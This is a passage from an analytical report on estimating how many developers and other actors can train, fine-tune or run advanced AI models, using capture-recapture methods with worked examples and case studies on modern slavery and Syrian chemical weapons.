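| Source | What it counts | Activity | Main undercount | Main overcount | Delay | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model databases | Announced models | Training | Secret and obscure models | One company under several names | Two weeks to several months | Research groups; public |
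| Registries | Companies that report | Mostly training | Actors below the threshold or abroad | Companies in several registries | Weeks to months | Governments; mostly secret |
| Chip and data center records | Chips, sites and owners | Training | Renters and small sites | Owners that never train a model | Three months or more | Chip designers and research groups |
| Cloud customer records | Paying customers | All three | Actors with their own chips | Customers doing other work | Days | Cloud companies; confidential |
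| Downloads | Requests for files | Running | Shared copies and other sites | Automated repeat requests | Days | Hosting sites; totals public |
| Uploads | Published fine-tunes | Fine-tuning | Private fine-tunes | Copies and format conversions | Days | Hosting sites; public |
| Hardware surveys and sales | Machines with enough memory | Running | Rented machines | Owners who never run a model | A month or more | Valve and manufacturers |
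| Internet scans | Exposed machines | Running | Private machines | Several machines with one owner | Months | Security researchers |

Incomplete lists can be combined by matching the names on them and using the overlap to estimate how many actors are on no list. This is better than using only the longest list, which would leave out developers that appear only on the shorter ones, or adding the lists together, which would count most large companies several times. The method works only for sources that name actors doing the same thing, which in practice means the sources on training, since download totals and hardware surveys contain no names.

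### Estimating a total from two lists

The method is called capture-recapture, or multiple systems estimation when it uses more than two lists. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains it with fish. Someone catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back, then later catches another 100 and finds that 20 have marks. The first catch was therefore about 20% of the pond, which must hold about 500 fish. With two lists of n1 and n2 names that share m names:

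estimated total = n1 × n2 ÷ m

In an invented example, a registry lists 12 developers, chip records list 15, and 9 are on both. The registry contains 60% of the developers in the chip records. If it also contains 60% of all developers, the total is:

12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20

The two lists name 18 different developers, so an estimated two are on neither. Because the lists are short, the result is sensitive to chance. With 8 matches instead of 9, the estimate would be 22.5, and with 10 it would be 18.

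### Do the assumptions hold for AI developers?

The formula assumes that the analyst has matched the names correctly. If three of the nine matches are missed because a company uses different names on the two lists, the estimate rises by half:

12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30

Such mistakes are likely with AI developers. DeepSeek might appear under its own name in a registry but as High-Flyer in chip records, and a data center often belongs to a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Chinese companies are even harder to match. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the public version of its list of large chip clusters hides the names of Chinese systems to protect its sources. Anyone matching that list against a registry would therefore miss every Chinese developer that appears on both.

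Matching doesn't have to be perfect, because the formula uses only the number of matches, and false matches can cancel out missed ones. The 2017 paper *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* describes a simulation that recovered the right total even though the software grouped few of the records correctly. The simulation was designed to show that this was possible, so it isn't evidence that errors usually cancel. With only a few dozen developers, checking each name by hand is safer.

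The formula also assumes a closed population, meaning nobody joins or leaves between the two lists. Suppose there are 20 developers when analysts compile the chip records, but five quit and five others start before the registry opens. If each list still catches the same share of developers, the expected overlap falls from 9 to 6.75 and the estimate rises to about 27. There were only 20 developers at either time. Using lists from the same month would mostly solve this.

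A more serious problem is that the lists may not be independent, meaning that being on one changes a developer's chance of being on the other. When one list borrows from another, the extra matches make the estimate too low. Epoch AI, for example, found some of the sites in its data center database through its own earlier list of clusters. If two of the nine matches in the example above exist only because the chip analysts started from the registry, removing them leaves 13 names and 7 matches in the chip records, and the estimate rises from 20 to about 22.

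Lists can also overlap less than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too high. An American registry and a Chinese one might share almost no names, and if they share none, the formula gives no answer. Differences in disclosure can have a similar effect. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined 62 AI systems and found that all 35 open-weight systems had an estimate of training compute, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had none. A list of models with known compute therefore over-represents open-weight developers, and it may overlap too little with a list that over-represents closed ones.

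### Large firms and hidden actors

Even lists compiled separately tend to include the same large firms. Suppose there are 10 large developers, each with a 90% chance of being on any given list, and 30 small ones, each with a 10% chance. Each list will have about 12 names, 9 large developers and 3 small ones. About 8.4 names will be on both, almost all of them large:

12 × 12 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 17

The true total is 40. The lists are nearly complete only for large developers, but their large overlap makes them look nearly complete overall. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) proves that with two lists, this kind of difference in coverage always lowers the estimate when the population is large. In one of the paper's examples, the estimate is only five-ninths of the true number.

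Coverage in real AI lists is very uneven. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 its cluster list covered 43% of the computing power at Meta, 20% at Microsoft, 10% at Amazon's cloud division and none at Apple. It covered only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. A second list built from English-language news would probably have the same gaps.

One solution is to make the second list a random sample. Britain did something similar after its 2011 census, using a separate survey to estimate how many people the census had missed. If every developer in the example had a 50% chance of being on the second list, that list would have 20 names, 6 of them also on the first, and the estimate would be 12 × 20 ÷ 6 = 40, the correct number. This works even if the first list favors large firms. But a random sample of AI developers has to be drawn from a larger list, such as a list of all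 large cloud customers, and only the cloud companies have that.

The overlap between lists cannot reveal an actor that hides from all of them. If five secret state laboratories joined the 40 developers, both lists and the estimate would stay the same. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) therefore aims to estimate only the "observable" population, the people who have some chance of being recorded.

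Chip production can at least set an upper limit on the number of hidden developers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect analysts could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100s, a million chips could equip at most 31 hidden developers. The real number is probably far lower, since many of those chips must belong to ordinary small companies. The limit doesn't cover secret projects inside known companies.

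### Using three or more lists

A third list helps measure how much the other two depend on each other. Suppose it has 10 developers, 6 of them in the registry and 5 in the chip records. If those two lists were independent, about 3 of the 10 would be on both. If 5 are on both, the lists are clearly connected, and the analyst can correct the estimate for that.

The correction assumes that the connection is just as strong among developers the third list missed. Nobody can test this, because it depends on developers that are on no list. Binette and Steorts calculated what happens when three-quarters of a population is missing from every list and some members are easier to find than others. Adding a third list to the first two reduced the error considerably, but adding three more made almost no difference. Even fairly small differences in how easy members were to find produced estimates about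 half the true size.

Extra lists also divide the data into smaller groups. With five lists, there are 31 combinations of lists a developer could appear on, so with 20 developers most combinations would be empty. For a population this small, three good lists are probably better than six poor ones.

When some actors are much harder to find than others, an analyst can settle for a minimum. The statistician Anne Chao proposed one in 1987, and *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) gives the usual formula:

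minimum total = n + f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

Here n is the number of different names across all the lists, f1 is the number that appear exactly once, and f2 is the number that appear exactly twice. If many names appear only once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all.

Three lists of the 40 developers above would typically name about 18 of them, with 8 on one list, 3 on two lists and 7 on all three:

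18 + 8² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 29

This estimate is closer to the true number, 40, than the two-list estimate of 17, and it is below 40, as a minimum should be. But it is only a minimum if the names have been matched correctly. One missed match would turn a developer on two lists into two developers on one list each, raising the estimate to 19 + 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 44, which is above the true number.

### The estimate of modern slavery in the UK

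Victims of modern slavery, such as forced labor, are another population that ordinary surveys can't reach. In 2013 British authorities knew of 2,744 potential victims. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, sorted them into five lists by who had reported them: local authorities, charities, police and the National Crime Agency, other government bodies, and the public. He used the overlaps between the lists to estimate a total of 10,000 to 13,000, so the authorities knew of only 20% to 30% of potential victims. The government used the estimate in the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

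The lists were not independent. People known to local authorities were more likely to be known to charities and the police, perhaps because these bodies referred cases to one another. But people known to charities were less likely to be known to government bodies, possibly because some charities were reluctant to share information. Silverman's model allowed for these connections. He warned that the findings were tentative and that unmatched records might have made the total slightly too high.

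The estimate drew strong criticism. *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) challenged the use of the method for this purpose, and its supporters replied. According to Binette and Steorts, the two sides disagreed about whether the assumptions were sound, how stable the result was and how accurate it could be. Statisticians had argued over similar points since the 1820s, when the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up a plan to estimate population this way.

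Later work supported part of the criticism. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, found that a small share of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of them. Binette and Steorts tried a newer version of the method on the same data and got 10,000 to 15,000 victims under one rule for deciding which connections between lists to include, and 10,000 to 30,000 under a very slightly stricter rule. Only 221 of the 2,744 people, about 8%, were on more than one list, and the whole estimate depended on them. In *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (Office for National Statistics, 2020), Silverman wrote that his work "was always tentative".

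Binette and Steorts also tested the method on numbers they already knew. They took one list, such as the 94 people known to local authorities, and used the other lists to estimate how many people were on it. The best of four approaches gave a 95% interval that contained the true number about 90% of the time, and the worst gave one that did so about 60% of the time. All four tended to estimate too low. These results are encouraging for a rough estimate, though people on an official list are probably easier to find than people on none.

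Judging by the British figures, the low end of a capture-recapture estimate can be reported with more confidence than the high end. The low end stayed at about 10,000 when the rule changed, while the high end doubled. An analyst could also easily repeat the known-answer test for AI, by checking whether overlaps among other lists lead to a total near 12, the number of developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

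### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Arms control inspectors have experience with actors that have a reason to hide. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and had to declare its whole program. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later confirmed that all its declared production facilities had been destroyed. But OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) concludes that, 12 years on, the declaration still can't be considered accurate and complete.

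Syria had declared 26 locations in its chemical weapons program. The OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. After the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit sites, interview former weapons experts and copy thousands of pages of documents. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, and thought Syria might have been required to declare at least four of them. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In August they confirmed that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

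A regulator could make the same mistake with an AI registry by confirming that every entry is accurate and then assuming the registry is complete. Checking for missing developers requires evidence that didn't come from the developers, such as chip sales. A regulator could also make the opposite mistake of treating every suspected case as confirmed. Most of the 100 suspected sites are still unconfirmed, and a company with 32,000 unexplained chips may be running a chatbot.

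Independent checks work best for large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such data centers worldwide. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers exceed 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and data centers that small look like ordinary commercial buildings. A 90-day training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 H100s, or 3 to 5 megawatts, so satellites could easily miss a developer at that threshold. They would not help find people who run models.

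Even good access may not produce a complete list. In Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible. Chemical weapons leave barrels, bombs and contaminated soil, while someone who deletes a copy of a model's weights may leave no trace of it.

### Has anyone tried this with AI developers?

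No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of AI developers. The closest equivalent is Epoch AI's check on its cluster list, which compares the number of chips on the list with estimates of how many exist. This estimates the share of chips the list misses, but a list that misses 80% of the chips could miss a larger or smaller share of the developers.

Researchers have used the method to estimate how complete other databases are. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) reviews tests on Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. In these tests, repeated entries by different people take the place of repeated catches of fish. The estimates approached the true total for five of the eight kinds of entry tested. A few very active volunteers can distort the result, so some versions of the method limit how many new entries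 each volunteer can contribute to the estimate.

Epoch AI could try something similar with little effort, because it finds models through both a weekly automated search and its staff. If it recorded which models each found independently, the overlap would give a rough estimate of how many both missed. The estimate would probably be too low, since both find famous models more easily.

### Expert judgment and step-by-step estimates

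Where lists can't be matched, analysts can ask experts for a low, middle and high figure and combine the answers. This is quick, and experts may know about projects that no database contains. Metaculus forecasters estimated this way that there were six frontier labs. But experts read many of the same sources, so they may agree only because they share blind spots. Asking them similar questions with known answers would show whether their ranges are usually wide enough.

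The alternative is to start from a measured figure and adjust it one step at a time, so that readers can check each step and replace it when better data appear. But a flaw in the starting data carries through to the result. For example, Kumar and Manning consider their median forecast closer to a lower bound because Epoch AI's database is missing some models. For smaller models, they think the high end of their forecast may sometimes be more accurate than the median.

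Multiplying the extremes of several uncertain numbers can produce a misleadingly wide range. If three numbers could each be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 27, but all three are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the product should usually be within a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, of the true value.

### Estimated ranges for late 2026

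For training, a reasonable starting point is the estimate that 16 to 28 developers have passed 10^25 FLOP. Five of them (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) clearly have the chips and staff for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that between a quarter and three-quarters of the others could also do one now, using chips they own or rent, and that the estimate misses up to 10 capable actors, such as state laboratories:

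Low: 5 + 11 × 0.25 ≈ 8

High: 5 + 23 × 0.75 + 10 ≈ 32

About 8 to 32 actors could therefore train a model above 10^26 FLOP, compared with 1 to 9 that probably have done so. The share of the others that could do it is estimated by judgment, based mainly on cost. A company that could pay $16 million for a 10^25 FLOP run can't necessarily pay $163 million for one ten times as large.

More actors could reach 10^25 FLOP within a year. If there are one to four of them for every developer that has already reached it, the total is 32 to 140. About three times as many countries developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons as acquired them. That ratio falls within the assumed range, but it is weak support because chips are much easier to rent than uranium plants.

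The ranges for fine-tuning and running models involve more guesswork. The last column of this table is calculated by treating each assumed range as a 90% interval and the errors as independent.

| Actors able to | Starting figure | Assumptions | All low to all high | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a small model | 123,000 published fine-tunes of Qwen models | 2 to 10 per uploader; 1 to 10 other capable actors for each uploader | 25,000 to 680,000 | 40,000 to 420,000 |
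| Fine-tune a model the size of GLM-5.2 | The row above | 2% to 20% of them have the skill and money | 500 to 135,000 | 1,600 to 42,000 |
| Run a model with 12 billion weights at home | 22 million to 63 million suitable machines | 1% to 10% of owners know how | 220,000 to 6.3 million | 330,000 to 4.2 million |
| Run GLM-5.3 from their own copy | 410,100 downloads in about a week | 10 to 100 downloads per actor; 2 to 10 times as many actors by December | 8,200 to 410,000 | 14,000 to 240,000 |

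The Qwen family could have had at most 123,000 fine-tunes in August 2026, so the low ends of the fine-tuning estimates could be lower. But that number leaves out every other family of models. The estimate for GLM-5.3 assumes that everyone with a copy can use or rent a large enough server. It also leaves out copies from other sites.

The GLM-5.3 row is the most relevant of the four to a count of dangerous actors, because tests have shown that the model can write working exploits. More people could run it than already do. Most people who can already run a small model could download GLM-5.3 and rent a server within a day or two, so the third row is a rough guide to how many could run it.

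The errors may be less independent than assumed in the last column. For example, if automated systems cause more downloads than expected, they may also explain much of the growth since the first week. The wider ranges are safer for decisions in which an underestimate would be harmful.

Counting the accounts behind the Qwen fine-tunes and the GLM-5.3 downloads would replace two of these guesses with measured numbers. Estimating how many people fine-tune models without publishing them would still require a survey.
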